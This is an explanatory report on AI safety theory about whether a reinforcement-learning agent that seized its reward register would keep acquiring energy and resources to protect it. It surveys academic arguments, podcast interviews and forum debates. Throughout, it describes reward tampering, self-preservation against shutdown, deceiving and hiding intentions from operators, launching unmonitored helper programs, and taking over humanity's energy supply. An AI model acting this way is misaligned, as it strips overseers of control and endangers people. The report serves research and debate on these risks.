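# Would an AI that seized its own reward signal ever stop gathering resources to protect it?

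## What it means to seize a reward signal and keep it

Reinforcement learning trains software, largely by trial and error, to collect a numerical score called reward, which stands in for whatever the designers want done. AI companies now use this method to fine-tune the language models behind chatbots. Theorists have worried for well over a decade that a capable enough program would take control of the score itself, since that is a surer way to get a high score than doing the work. This is usually called wireheading. A narrower dispute is whether such a program would then sit idle with its score at the maximum or go on gathering energy and materials to keep the score there.

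At each step, the program, or agent, selects an action and then receives an observation of its surroundings and a reward, often a number between 0 and 1. It does not initially know how its actions affect its rewards, so it has to learn this from its past actions and the observations and rewards that followed. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent's objective as the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The expected sum is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Because the objective includes later rewards, the agent has a reason to plan, and may give up one point now to gain ten later. A program that maximised only its next reward would never make that trade.

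For a general-purpose agent working in the real world, the reward is a value in a computer's memory, whether a person typed it in or a scoring program calculated it, and the agent's actions might reach that computer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that such an agent doesn't fit the textbook picture, in which reward comes from outside the world the agent acts on and the agent can raise it only by changing that world.

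### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes the best-known argument that an advanced agent would try to seize its reward signal. Michael Cohen, the lead author, explains the argument step by step in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. It starts with a thought experiment that rules out the obvious suspicion that somebody chose a bad thing to reward.

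Suppose a magic box always correctly displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, character-recognition software reads the digits from the image, and a computer gives the agent that number as its reward. The agent learns how its actions change the number and picks actions that raise it. Since the display is always correct, this setup seems ideal.

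After a while the agent has a long record of rewards, and two models fit it equally well. In the distal model, reward equals the number the box displays, while in the proximal model it equals the number the camera records. (Proximal means nearer to the agent's own computation.) If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always been the same, so no amount of past data can show which model is correct.

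The agent can test the two models with a sheet of paper. Suppose the box displays 0.6, and the agent arranges for a sheet with a 1 on it to hang in front of the camera. The distal model, in which the reward is the number on the box, predicts 0.6. The proximal model, in which the reward is the number the camera sees, predicts 1. The software reads the 1 from the camera and records it as the agent's reward, so a rational learner drops the distal model. This test could not have refuted the proximal model instead, because reward reaches the agent only through the camera and software. The agent can break the connection between the box and the reward while the connection between the camera and the reward stays intact. This is why Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the hypothesis that what satisfied people was the sending of the reward itself.

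One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea suggested teaching the agent that paper does not count by putting a sheet in front of the camera a few times during training and marking those rewards as wrong. Cohen imagined doing this with a button. He replied that the proximal model would still fit the training data if it were amended to say that reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. This makes the model a little more complicated, and if designers could add enough complications, the agent might never consider it. Cohen thought that worth investigating but did not claim it would work.

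A hypothesis could also tie reward to a point further along the chain than the camera, such as the output of the character-recognition software, the signal on a wire, or the contents of a memory cell. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) had already described the ambiguity at the memory cell, where reward could mean either what the human operator gives or what the computer has stored. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both descriptions predict past rewards perfectly.

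### What the argument assumes about the agent

Two hypotheses that fit the data do not yet make an agent that goes and finds out which is true. For that, the 2022 argument needs four assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes recognising when information is worth paying for.
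3. It has no strong prior bias towards the distal model.
4. It can experiment cheaply.

Cohen supports the first assumption with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with fifty tries at each. To do well, it has to spend the early tries working out what earns points and the rest earning them. Much useful work is similar, because the goal becomes clear only along the way. Cohen notes a limit to the second assumption. An agent that thinks one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other, and has only five rewards left to collect, should not bother to test anything. The assumption is not trivially true either, because Cohen deliberately designed an agent that violates it.

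The third assumption seems to depend most on circumstances. For a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is a very simple hypothesis, while "reward comes from a computer on planet Earth recording a win" requires a model of the planet, the computer and the wiring. The program has no other use for that model and can hardly test it by moving pawns, so it would sensibly treat the distal model, that reward comes from winning, as settled. For an agent whose ordinary work already requires it to understand cameras and computers, the extra hypothesis adds almost no complexity. The argument therefore applies to general agents acting in the world, but not to narrow ones. The fourth assumption, that the agent can experiment without giving up much reward, is also easy to meet for an agent with many possible actions and much time ahead of it, but harder for one that counts only its next few rewards,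 since even a short test uses up a good share of them.

In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their argument may seem to rest on a lot of assumptions, but they say each is plausible. That seems fair for an idealised, broadly competent reward-maximiser. Whether real systems trained by reinforcement learning pursue reward at all is a separate and disputed question.

### Taking control of the register

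The agent gains very little by putting up a sheet of paper for a moment, because the operators see it, take it down and perhaps switch the machine off. An agent that plans with the proximal model would therefore aim for lasting control of its reward signal.

In this report, the "reward register" is the physical place, such as a sensor or a memory cell, whose value the agent's algorithm treats as reward. An agent seizes its reward signal when it takes control of that value from people. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering with the information that goes into the scoring program from tampering with the program or its output. It also distinguishes the reward the designers intended from the reward the agent observes. The two may match before seizure, but afterwards the observed reward can stay at its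 maximum whatever happens to the intended reward.

When would an agent make the switch? Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked this out for an idealised learner with access to a "delusion box", a device that rewrites the agent's inputs, reward included, before they arrive. Let $p$ be the probability the agent gives to such a device being available, and $\bar r$ the reward per step it expects if the device is there and it leaves it alone. Setting the device to output a constant 1 is worth at least $p$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, where the second term generously supposes that, in a world without the device, honest work would earn full marks. The device is the better choice once

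$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from the intended task has to be two-thirds sure before it switches, and one that expects 0.9 has to be about 91% sure. In this model, doing well at the task delays the switch but does not rule it out, because the required confidence is below 100% whenever $\bar r$ is below 1.

Everitt and colleagues recall experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains, and forgot to eat and sleep. Unlike those rats, Ring and Orseau's agent can still reason and receive information from the world after it seizes its reward signal. In a second model, Ring and Orseau let the environment overwrite the agent's code, and consider a simple case in which the only possible replacement is a program that always collects a reward of 0. The optimal agent then receives a reward of 1 exactly when its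 original code is still running, so it behaves just like an agent whose sole task is to survive. They argue this for that special case and for an agent that already knows its environment completely, though they expect a learning agent to eventually behave the same way.

Cohen made the same point about the memory cell on Hear This Idea. An agent that only set the cell to its maximum would predict that people would shut it down the next day, and one day of full reward is little to an agent that plans years ahead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that the agent would need electricity and spare parts.

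### Counting the steps that remain

Once the register reads its maximum, the agent has no way to make it read higher. (This depends on reward having a ceiling, as it does in all the models above.) Only the length of time that it stays there can improve. Set the maximum at 1 per step, and suppose for simplicity that losing the register is permanent and leaves a reward of 0 ever after. Let $S(t)$ be the probability that the register is still intact $t$ steps from now, with $S(0)=1$. The expected sum of future rewards is then the expected number of future steps at maximum reward:

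$$E[N] = S(0) + S(1) + S(2) + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} S(t).$$

Everything the agent does after seizure, on this objective, it does to make that sum larger.

The article in The Conversation describes the aim slightly differently, as raising the probability that the camera "sees a 1 forevermore". Taken literally, that is a different quantity from the expected number of steps. If every step carries the same small risk of loss, the probability of lasting forever is zero however small the risk, so it can't be used to distinguish a good plan from a bad one. The expected number of steps is more useful here because it rises as the risk falls.

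The risk at each step is the hazard rate, $h$, which is the chance per unit of time that something destroys, alters or switches off the register, given that it has survived so far. The chance of surviving to the next step is the chance of surviving to this one multiplied by one minus the hazard rate, $S(t+1) = S(t)\,(1-h(t))$. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the hazard rate in continuous time as $-S'(t)/S(t)$, which comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. If $h$ is constant, the sum above equals $1/h$. At a hazard of one in a thousand, the agent can expect 1,000 steps at maximum reward, and at half that hazard it can expect 2,000.

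If the agent could ever bring the hazard to zero, the sum would be infinite, and two plans of infinite value have no order between them. There are two common ways of keeping it finite. A horizon is how far into the future the agent counts reward. With a sharp horizon of $H$ steps the sum simply stops after $H$ terms, and no plan can be worth more than $H$. A discount factor, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 by which each later step's reward is multiplied, so that the objective becomes

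$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} S(t).$$

Rewards in the far future count more when $\gamma$ is closer to 1. Chen and colleagues give $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the effective horizon, a rough measure of how long future rewards remain significant. When $\gamma = 0.99$, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one.

In this formula, a constant hazard has the same effect as discounting. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) show in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that an agent facing a known, constant risk of not surviving to collect its reward should value the future exactly as a discounting agent does. A 1% chance of loss at every step shrinks distant rewards by the same amount as a discount factor of 0.99. However, an agent that has seized its register might be able to reduce the hazard with a thicker wall or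 a spare power supply, while neither would change the discount factor, which is part of the agent's objective.

The disagreement is over how much the agent would do to reduce the hazard. Cohen and colleagues hold that some risk would always remain, so the agent would never stop and would eventually use all available energy to reduce it. The opposing view is that a small, hidden device would already make the register about as safe as it could be, and that conspicuous defenses might only add to the danger. The answer may instead depend on $H$ and $\gamma$, in which case an agent that counts only near rewards would stop early, while one that counts distant rewards almost in full would continue for a very long time.

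## The view that protection never ends

In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter write that an agent in control of its reward signal would compete with people for every joule of usable energy on Earth, because it would want all of it for a fortress around its camera. The argument, which they share with Osborne, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent picks the actions that bring it the most expected future reward, and it has learned that reward is whatever its register reads.
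2. However well the agent protects the register, the chance of keeping it at its maximum stays below 1.
3. "More energy can always be employed to reduce the risk", as Cohen and Hutter put it.
4. Using energy costs the agent nothing, except where it leads to less reward.
5. The agent therefore takes all the energy it can get and uses it for protection.

The experiment with the sheet of paper is meant to establish the first premise. It is also hard to dispute that no physical object is ever perfectly safe. The claim about energy requires not only that some risk always remains but also that energy can always reduce it, because a danger that nobody can reduce gives the agent no reason to build anything.

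Let $E$ be the energy the agent devotes to protection, and let $V(E)$ be the expected number of future steps at maximum reward, cut off at a horizon or discounted so that it stays finite. Marginal protection is the amount by which one more unit of energy reduces the chance of losing the register. If it is above zero at every level of $E$, $V(E)$ keeps rising, and the best choice is the largest $E$ the agent can obtain.

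The agent gains from more protection even when returns diminish. Suppose each unit of energy halves the chance of loss. Ten units cut it to about a thousandth of its original value, and twenty to about a millionth. The twenty-first unit reduces the risk very little, but the agent has no better use for it. So there is no stopping point, a level beyond which more protection would not serve the agent's objective. Cohen told Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, that the agent would have an "insatiable appetite for more energy". This leads to conflict with people because the supply is finite. He added that in a world with infinite resources he would be extremely uncertain about what would happen.

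### What if a comet comes?

On the podcast Hear This Idea, an interviewer suggested that the agent might just seal off its surroundings, hold sheets of paper in front of the camera and stop people from interfering. "But what if a comet comes?" Cohen asked. The interviewer replied that there must be some trade-off with the effort of preparing for one.

Cohen answered that people intuitively feel that using energy is bad, but that it is unclear how anyone would build this into an agent. The agent just picks actions to maximise reward. If it can raise the probability of maximal reward for the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$, it will do so.

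That improvement is tiny. The chance of failure falls by $9 \times 10^{-7}$, and a failure loses at most the whole million years, so the improvement is worth at most 0.9 years of maximum reward, or about eleven months in a million years. No government would give a country's power stations to a project with so small a benefit, because people need the electricity for other things, but the agent in the argument has no other use for it. Cohen's figures illustrate the argument rather than estimate the danger from comets, and they leave out how much energy the improvement would take. In his argument the amount doesn't matter, as long as the energy is available and could not protect the register better in some other way.

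A penalty for using energy would limit the agent only if it were applied somewhere that seizing the register does not affect, such as the part of the program that compares plans. If the scoring program instead subtracted a little reward for each joule, an agent that had seized its register would escape the penalty, because the register would read 1 however much energy the agent used. With a penalty of $c$ per unit of energy in the comparison of plans, the agent would maximise $V(E) - cE$ and stop once another unit added less than $c$ to $V$. Cohen said that it was unclear how to do something like this, but did not say that it was impossible.

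### Why changing one number is not enough

The same interviewer doubted that a takeover was needed, because an agent clever enough to build a comet defence could surely change a line of its own code, which is easier than taking over the world.

Cohen replied that editing the memory cell, though easy, would not be enough, because people could still reverse the edit or shut the agent down. It could be optimal for the agent to edit the cell and also take the harder step of preventing people from ever reversing the edit. The agent would have to hide the edit or delay it until people could no longer respond.

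The interviewers suggested other shortcuts, such as the agent rewriting itself to believe in the distal model again and going back to doing what people wanted. Cohen objected that the agent would be discarding a hypothesis its observations had given it no reason to reject, and could be giving up all the available reward if that hypothesis was right. The interviewers also suggested that an agent maximising its average reward could erase its memory of days when its reward was low. Cohen knew of no model consistent with the agent's past data in which forgetting a low reward would count as obtaining a high one. He also thought that switching from total to average reward would not change the basic behaviour, since the agent would still seek a long run of 1s to raise the average.

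He gave another reason for the agent to leave its own machinery alone. Once things are going extremely well, untried actions become less attractive because they might damage the agent's ability to act. The other interviewer compared it to a person performing their own brain surgery. The same reason counts somewhat against building vast defences. Converting a planet's energy supply into defences is also untried, and an agent already nearly certain of its reward would have to consider what could go wrong. Cohen could answer that a comet defence, unlike a change to the computer itself, can be built and tested far from the computer. Still, the agent would have to weigh the risks of each new project against the risk it removes.

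Cohen extends the reasoning about people in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* ("X-risk" is short for existential risk). He considers an agent that doesn't try to block its off-switch because its designers have made it plan as if nobody will ever press the switch. The agent might still start a second program to help secure its reward, since a plan that works without further input from the agent is more robust. If people then pressed the switch, the second program would keep guarding the agent's reward channel, and could keep gathering resources to do so, even though the agent's computer might no longer be running.

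### What the fortress would have to keep out

The Conversation lists asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans as things that could damage the camera. The earlier *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reached a similar conclusion about the agent's reward function, the rule that assigns rewards to outcomes. In its model, the agent has an incentive to preserve this function and to block any physical process that could corrupt it if the agent did nothing, whether or not a person is behind the process.

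Cohen and colleagues say much less about what the fortress would consist of, but the threats suggest most of it.

| Threat | How the register could be lost | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| People | They remove the paper, overwrite the memory or switch off the computer | Surveillance, barriers, removing people's ability to intervene |
| Comets and asteroids | An impact destroys the site | A deflection system, deep shelters, distant copies |
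| Cosmic rays | A particle alters a stored value or damages a chip | Shielding, duplicate memory |
| Worn parts | The hardware fails with age | Spare parts, and the materials and factories to make more |
| Lost power | The computer stops | Generators the agent controls, reserves of fuel |

These threats would not all require the same response. People are the most urgent threat, since they can act within hours, but an agent could remove that threat permanently. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that has glued a photograph of a smiling person over its camera. The agent might eliminate anyone who could take the photograph down. If it succeeded, it would gain little from more protection against people.

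Worn parts and lost power are different because they recur for as long as the computer exists, so the agent would need a steady supply of resources, though not necessarily a growing one. The agent's reason to keep expanding comes mainly from rare threats, because it could always prepare for a larger comet. Once it had dealt with people, power and repairs, it would use nearly everything else it acquired to prepare for events that would probably never happen. The Oxford article accepts this, answering "Absolutely" to the question of whether the agent would use an extraordinary amount of energy to guard against the remote possibility of a comet.

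### Winning the energy from people

Wanting all the energy on Earth is not the same as getting it. Four assumptions led the agent to test its models and adopt the proximal one, and Cohen and colleagues add two more to get from there to a catastrophe. His follow-up essay gives their wording, which in slightly plainer terms is:

- **Assumption five:** If nobody can conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules an achievement out, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough choice of actions.
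- **Assumption six:** A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less-than-optimal one in a game, if winning is possible.

Assumption five supports the claim that some course of action would give the agent lasting control of its register and the energy around it. Felton (2022), in *Google Deepmind Scientist Warns AI Existential Catastrophe "Not Just Possible, But Likely"*, quotes the 2022 article on how this might begin. An agent that could only print text on a screen might trick its operator into giving it more direct ways to act. With an internet connection, it could set up countless unmonitored helpers. Hutter works at DeepMind, but the company denied any part in the article, as Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper* reported.

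Assumption six supports the claim that people would fail to stop the agent. The article calls the contest an "oppositional game", in which the agent and its helpers try to use all available energy to secure reward while people try to keep some for uses such as growing food.

Neither assumption affects how much energy the agent would want. An agent that could take over the world, and was certain to win, might still have a use for only one power station.

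An agent might still take over even if protection had a stopping point, which would refute the claim that it would seek every joule. Cohen thinks an agent that did anything that looked bad without taking over would be shut off. Even an agent with modest needs might therefore have to overpower people to stop them from switching it off.

In his essay, he estimates how likely the assumptions are to fail, using his own judgement rather than measurements. The estimates apply to a future in which at least ten groups run extremely advanced agents without trying to avoid his argument, and he deliberately chose figures that favour survival. He gives a 15% chance that assumption five fails for at least a tenth of those agents, and a 5% chance that assumption six fails for at least a hundredth of them.

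Developers could design a system so that assumption five is false. In an earlier paper, Cohen proposed sealing the agent and its human operator in a room, with tripwires that end the session if anything threatens the seal. The agent would count only the reward it received before the operator left. There might then be a theoretical argument that it could not reach the outside world in time to benefit. Cohen thinks this could work, but expects few developers to do it unless the law requires it.

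The figure for assumption six is low in large part because of how he defines the agents. By "dangerously advanced" he means able to take over the world if it wanted to, and he says the assumption amounts to saying that this concept is coherent. He makes no such claim about "merely Einstein-level agents". The 5% is therefore not an estimate of whether anyone will build an agent that can win.

One interviewer pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that it is very hard, but he did not expect rival AI agents to keep each other in check. If two were about equally capable, he thought they would cooperate to secure both their rewards and leave people out, since most of what they needed would serve them both. For example, a comet deflection system would protect both their registers. He thought a standoff between agents with directly opposed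 goals would be very unstable, because any small advantage could decide it.

### Electricity and replacement parts

Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and eleven co-authors make a related argument in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They compare the agent to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish. Once it has grown into a grizzly, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands and has no further reason to do the tricks. An agent able to write its own reward would likewise have no further reason to do the tasks it was rewarded for.

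The agent would understand that people might notice its tampering. Since its objective covers reward "from now to the end of times", its best plan includes preventing anyone from turning off the computer or stopping the tampering. The computer also needs electricity and, from time to time, new parts. To secure both, the agent might take control of its surroundings, and that control "may extend to much of human society and economic infrastructure".

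This gives the agent a reason to control an economy even without the threat of comets. An agent that wanted its computer to run for ten thousand years could not rely on a stockpile of chips, which would eventually run out. Making new ones takes specialised factories, which need machines, chemicals and power of their own. Bengio and his co-authors also say that before the takeover, the agent would hide its intentions and build up power until it had a workable plan. It might therefore look well behaved for a long time.

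They do not claim that the agent would acquire resources without limit. They write of "sufficient control", and a limited amount of control might be enough to keep one computer supplied with power and parts. A self-maintaining industrial system might be very large and still have a fixed size. They also cite Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives an agent some reason to acquire power, but an agent could have a reason to acquire some power without having a reason to acquire all of it.

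The paper also isn't independent support for the 2022 argument, because Cohen co-wrote both papers and the later one cites the earlier one for the claim that tampering is optimal. But it does show that a group of researchers could accept that an AI would seize its reward signal, deceive people and take over, without committing themselves to the claim that it would keep gathering resources for protection forever.

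Cohen has since broadened the argument about human control. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to thwart that control, not only those trained by reinforcement learning. On that view, an agent that wanted to build bridges would also have reason to resist being switched off, but it would need some of its steel for bridges. An agent that has seized its reward has no such competing use for resources and can put everything it acquires into protection, so it is the clearest case for asking whether protection ever ends.

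### The premises that carry the weight

The claim that more energy always helps is the premise most open to challenge. Cohen and Hutter's examples support it well for an agent that has only just secured its camera. But the conclusion follows only if the claim holds until the agent has all the energy on Earth. If at some point energy could not reduce the remaining dangers, or each new defence added as much risk as it removed, $V(E)$ would stop rising and the agent would have a stopping point, though it might be a very high one.

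The claim that the agent loses nothing by acquiring energy is strongest after a complete victory. Before that, acquiring energy can reduce its reward by drawing attention. Cohen answers that the agent would hide its preparations until people could no longer stop it, so Cohen accepts that acquiring energy has a downside until then.

The argument also needs a very long time horizon. Cohen acknowledged that a sufficiently short-sighted agent should not behave this way. Over a million years, his improvement in comet defence is worth up to eleven months of maximum reward. Over a single year, an equal fall in the chance of loss is worth less than half a minute, and a deflection system that took two years to build would be worth nothing. Bengio and his co-authors rely on reward continuing until the end of time, but their general description of reinforcement learning includes the word "discounted"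 in brackets before "rewards".

Some theoretical work supports a link between a long horizon and gathering resources. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a conjecture that when the discount factor is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. The conjecture extrapolates from results about simplified decision problems, in which shutdown closes off an agent's options. Because it concerns a tendency, it would not by itself show that the accumulation never ends.

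## The view that a small, hidden device is enough

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach made the case for a harmless outcome in a half-joking tweet, which said that a superintelligent AI will never bother with anything "harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a blog post about the tweet, contrasts this with Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Bach's AI would see how hard that was and alter itself until it no longer cared about paperclips. The post also points to the same idea in Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, where a clever enough machine compares doing its task with avoiding it and picks whichever is easier.

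*The Lebowski Theorem*, from a series of charitable readings of arguments against AI risk, takes the joke as a serious claim that an AI that goes wrong will most likely wirehead without causing a catastrophe. An AI able to kill everyone for the sake of paperclips could more easily bribe somebody to change its code, make a copy of itself with an easier reward function, or fire gamma rays at its memory until its utility counter reads the maximum.

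Bach's sentence covers what the AI would do instead of its task, but not what it would do afterwards. It also assumes that the AI wants to avoid effort, whereas a reward-maximiser would choose a harder plan if it kept the reward coming for longer. One of the shortcuts, making a copy with an easier reward function, wouldn't work because the copy would get the high reward and the original would get none of it.

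In an essay on wireheading, Tomasik (2014) doubts that most AIs would hack their reward. Simple learners usually couldn't work out how, although one might stumble into it, like a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb forever. An AI with a detailed model of the world and goals about that world could work it out but would not want to, because the result would be bad by its present goals. Tomasik isn't sure of this, and says he has heard of real AIs that did wirehead. He thinks the outcome depends on whether the agent judges an action by the utility function it has before acting or by the one it will have afterwards. A paperclip maximiser that uses its current utility function would leave its code alone, because rewriting itself to feel satisfied would lead to fewer paperclips.

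This does not refute the argument of Cohen and colleagues, because their agent has learned that reward is whatever its register reads, so seizing the register achieves its goal. But the before-and-after test matters again once the agent considers editing the parts of itself that plan and count.

### A battery in intergalactic space

*Did you check the claim that we have something dangerously unfriendly?* is a forum discussion of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which no real computer could run. One user listed three things such an agent might do after seizing its reward button: press the button and do nothing else, build a spaceship and fly off to live on solar power, or kill all humans so that nobody could ever shut it down. The user thought that a rational agent that understood it could die should fly away. Killing everyone would make endless button-pressing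 more likely if it worked, but it would take more resources and be more likely to fail because it is more complicated.

Forum users have also debated a more extreme version, in which the agent throws away most of its hardware and leaves for intergalactic space, where nobody would ever look for it, with the button and a large battery. The user who proposed this argued that such an agent has no real rivals, since it needs only the button and a small part of itself. The user also argued that the agent has no reason to kill people unless they threaten it, and that even then it has a reason to keep doing what they want, because a fight would endanger a button it already controls.

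A critic asked whether agents in general do better by taking part of their resources somewhere unfamiliar and leaving the rest to weaker rivals. That seems false as a general rule, since a paperclip maximiser that left Earth would give up a planet's worth of paperclips. But the defenders of hiding need it to be true only of an agent whose goal takes almost no resources to satisfy.

One proponent of this view argued that the agent could estimate the resources it would need to keep its reward button pressed for the expected lifetime of the universe, and take that much. If exterminating all known life would take more resources than that, the agent could get its supplies elsewhere and avoid wasting resources it might need later.

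The critic replied that this lifetime has no fixed end. In this context the end of the universe usually means the time when useful energy runs out, and for this agent that time depends partly on how much energy it has collected. A machine that uses power $P$ and has stored energy $E$ can run for a time $E/P$, so doubling the energy doubles the running time. The agent can't work out how much energy is enough unless something other than its energy supply sets the end date, such as a horizon in its objective or a limit in physics. The critic added that an agent unsure whether physics sets such a limit should gather resources now and study the question as it goes.

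The battery would also have to be very large to power the device for a very long time. Lithium-ion batteries store roughly 250 watt-hours per kilogram, so running a one-watt device for a million years would take about 35,000 tonnes of them, even if they never lost charge. A nuclear power source would weigh far less, but the fuel required would still grow in proportion to the running time.

Discarding hardware has risks too. A register holds reward only because the agent's program treats its value as reward, and the agent that Ring and Orseau describe collects a reward of 1 only while its original code is running. The device would therefore have to carry at least that program. If the agent also discards the parts that make it intelligent, it saves power but can no longer diagnose a fault and invent a repair. The smallest device that still counts as the agent might be much worse at maintaining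 itself than the machine that built it.

A comment under *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a very different outcome, in which a superintelligence "transforms all available matter into reward-button circuitry". If reward has a ceiling, a second button adds no reward while the first one works. The extra circuitry would then help only as a spare, so this outcome also depends on how much safer each spare makes the agent.

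### Comparing the risk of hiding with the risk of attacking

In the debate about the battery, the critic of hiding claimed that the agent obviously needed to eliminate any other agent with more than a 0.00001% chance of taking the button. The defender replied that this follows only if elimination is safer than hiding. Let $x$ be the chance of losing the register if the agent hides, and $y$ the chance of losing it if the agent attacks. If the two plans are otherwise equally good, the agent should attack only when $y < x$. An agent that takes tiny risks seriously must also consider the risk of losing a war. To be worth launching against a threat of one in ten million, the attack would have to fail less than once in ten million tries.

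The critic thought that $y$ was close to zero, because people would be slow and stupid compared with the agent. The critic considered hiding much more dangerous, since people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and the next might want to do more than press a button. On this view, $x$ has to include the chance that some future AI destroys or takes over the device, as well as the chance that people come looking for it. Distance helps against both, but an AI that was expanding for its own reasons could run into the device without searching for it.

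Winning might also give the agent more time, because it could then use the resources that people had been using. Suppose it can expect $T_h$ steps at maximum reward if it hides successfully and $T_a$ if it attacks successfully, and nothing if it fails. It should attack when

$$(1-y)\,T_a > (1-x)\,T_h.$$

Suppose hiding fails 1% of the time and attacking fails 40% of the time. If victory doubles the expected number of steps, attacking is worth $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ times $T_h$ and hiding only 0.99 times, so the agent should attack despite the higher risk. If victory adds only a tenth, attacking is worth $0.6 \times 1.1 = 0.66$ times $T_h$, and the agent should hide unless the chance of a failed attack drops below 10%.

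Someone who expects the agent to hide therefore has to show that $x$ stays low for the whole period over which the agent counts reward, even against AIs that do not exist yet, and that extra resources would not prolong the reward by much. Predicting an attack requires showing either that the agent would almost certainly win or that winning would bring it much more time. The forum users gave reasons but no evidence for any of these quantities. One suggested that many weaker or specialised AIs guarding resources could make a takeover too risky to be worth it, which would raise $y$.

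The comparison also treats hiding and gathering resources as alternatives, but an agent could leave Earth and then collect energy somewhere else. That might spare people a war, but the agent would still be gathering resources. To argue that it would stop, a defender of hiding must show that the agent needs few resources as well as that hiding is less risky.

People could instead give the agent what it wants, so that it has no need to hide or attack. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes that developers do this whenever a preference takes few resources to satisfy, for as long as they do not catch the AI undermining their control. It describes a hypothetical AI that would not swap a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1% chance of ending in 0. If developers promised this AI a reward of 1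 for each task, it would have little to gain from a takeover. It would rebel only if its chance of success were higher than 0.99 times its confidence that they would keep the promise. If it were 90% confident, it would need a chance of success above about 89%.

Developers can provide the reward the imagined AI wants for the task in front of it today, but not a million years of reward. Redwood Research lists preferences about things far away or in the future as hard to satisfy, because developers have little control over such things. Redwood Research also expects the arrangement to break down once AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity. An AI certain that it could take over would have little reason to rely on a promise, even if developers could easily keep it.

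### When every plan scores the same

The AIXI discussion gives a different reason for expecting the agent to press its button and do nothing else. If every plan that includes pressing the button leads to the same maximum reward, the agent gains nothing by also building a spaceship or a fortress.

This is correct for the reward at a single moment. Once the register reads 1, it reads 1 whether the agent spends that moment mending a power cable or ignoring it. The total over time is different, because a frayed cable can end the rewards that would have come later. Let $p(a)$ be the chance that the register survives to the next step if the agent takes action $a$, and let $V$ be the value of still having it then. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, and a reward of 0 forever after a loss, the value of the action is

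$$Q(a) = 1 + \gamma\,p(a)\,V.$$

Every action gets the same reward of 1, but the second part of its value depends on $p(a)$, the chance of survival. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $V$ is 90. If mending the cable raises that chance from 0.998 to 0.999, mending it is worth about 0.09 more than ignoring it, which is enough for a maximiser to mend it.

The mistake is easy to make because descriptions of wireheading often stress that the reward is constant. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for example, explains the delusion box argument by comparing a constant reward of 1 with the box to an average below 1 without it, though it warns that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs. The reward stays constant only while the device works, which depends on the AI's plan.

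Some agents would see a tie. If $\gamma$ is zero, the agent cares only about the present reward, and the second part of the formula disappears. The tie also holds for an agent that does not know it can be destroyed. The user who listed the three options expected AIXI to press its button until the electricity ran out. Someone objected that AIXI would care about its future because it plans far ahead. The reply was that AIXI doesn't regard its hardware as itself, so it would not expect its rewards to end if it unplugged itself. In terms of the formula, AIXI believes $p(a)$ is 1 for every action. The survival model of Ring and Orseau avoids this because its agent can foresee that something might overwrite its code.

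If the register could hold an infinite reward, all plans with some chance of another infinite reading, however reckless, would also tie, because each would have infinite expected value. Capping the reward would prevent this.

An agent could also create a tie by overwriting the part of its program that compares plans. Unlike changing the register, which affects the reward the agent receives, this edit would affect what it does next. If the comparison returned the maximum for every plan, including a plan to let the computer burn, the agent would have no basis for choosing between them. An agent that applied Tomasik's test would refuse to make this edit, because it would use its existing comparison to judge the result and predict that a machine with no preference between plans would soon lose its register. A learner with less foresight might make the edit by accident.

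Such an agent wouldn't necessarily be harmless. Its indifference would give it no reason to either choose or avoid a dangerous plan, and it might have done a lot of damage before it reached that state. It would do nothing to stop people from switching it off, and its developers would probably then try another design. Tomasik reports that when he asked the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber about wireheading, Schmidhuber replied that the AIs that did not wirehead would be the ones to survive. Similar selection would occur among those that did, because people could switch off the idle ones and the ones that defended their registers would remain.

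### Editing the clock or the counter

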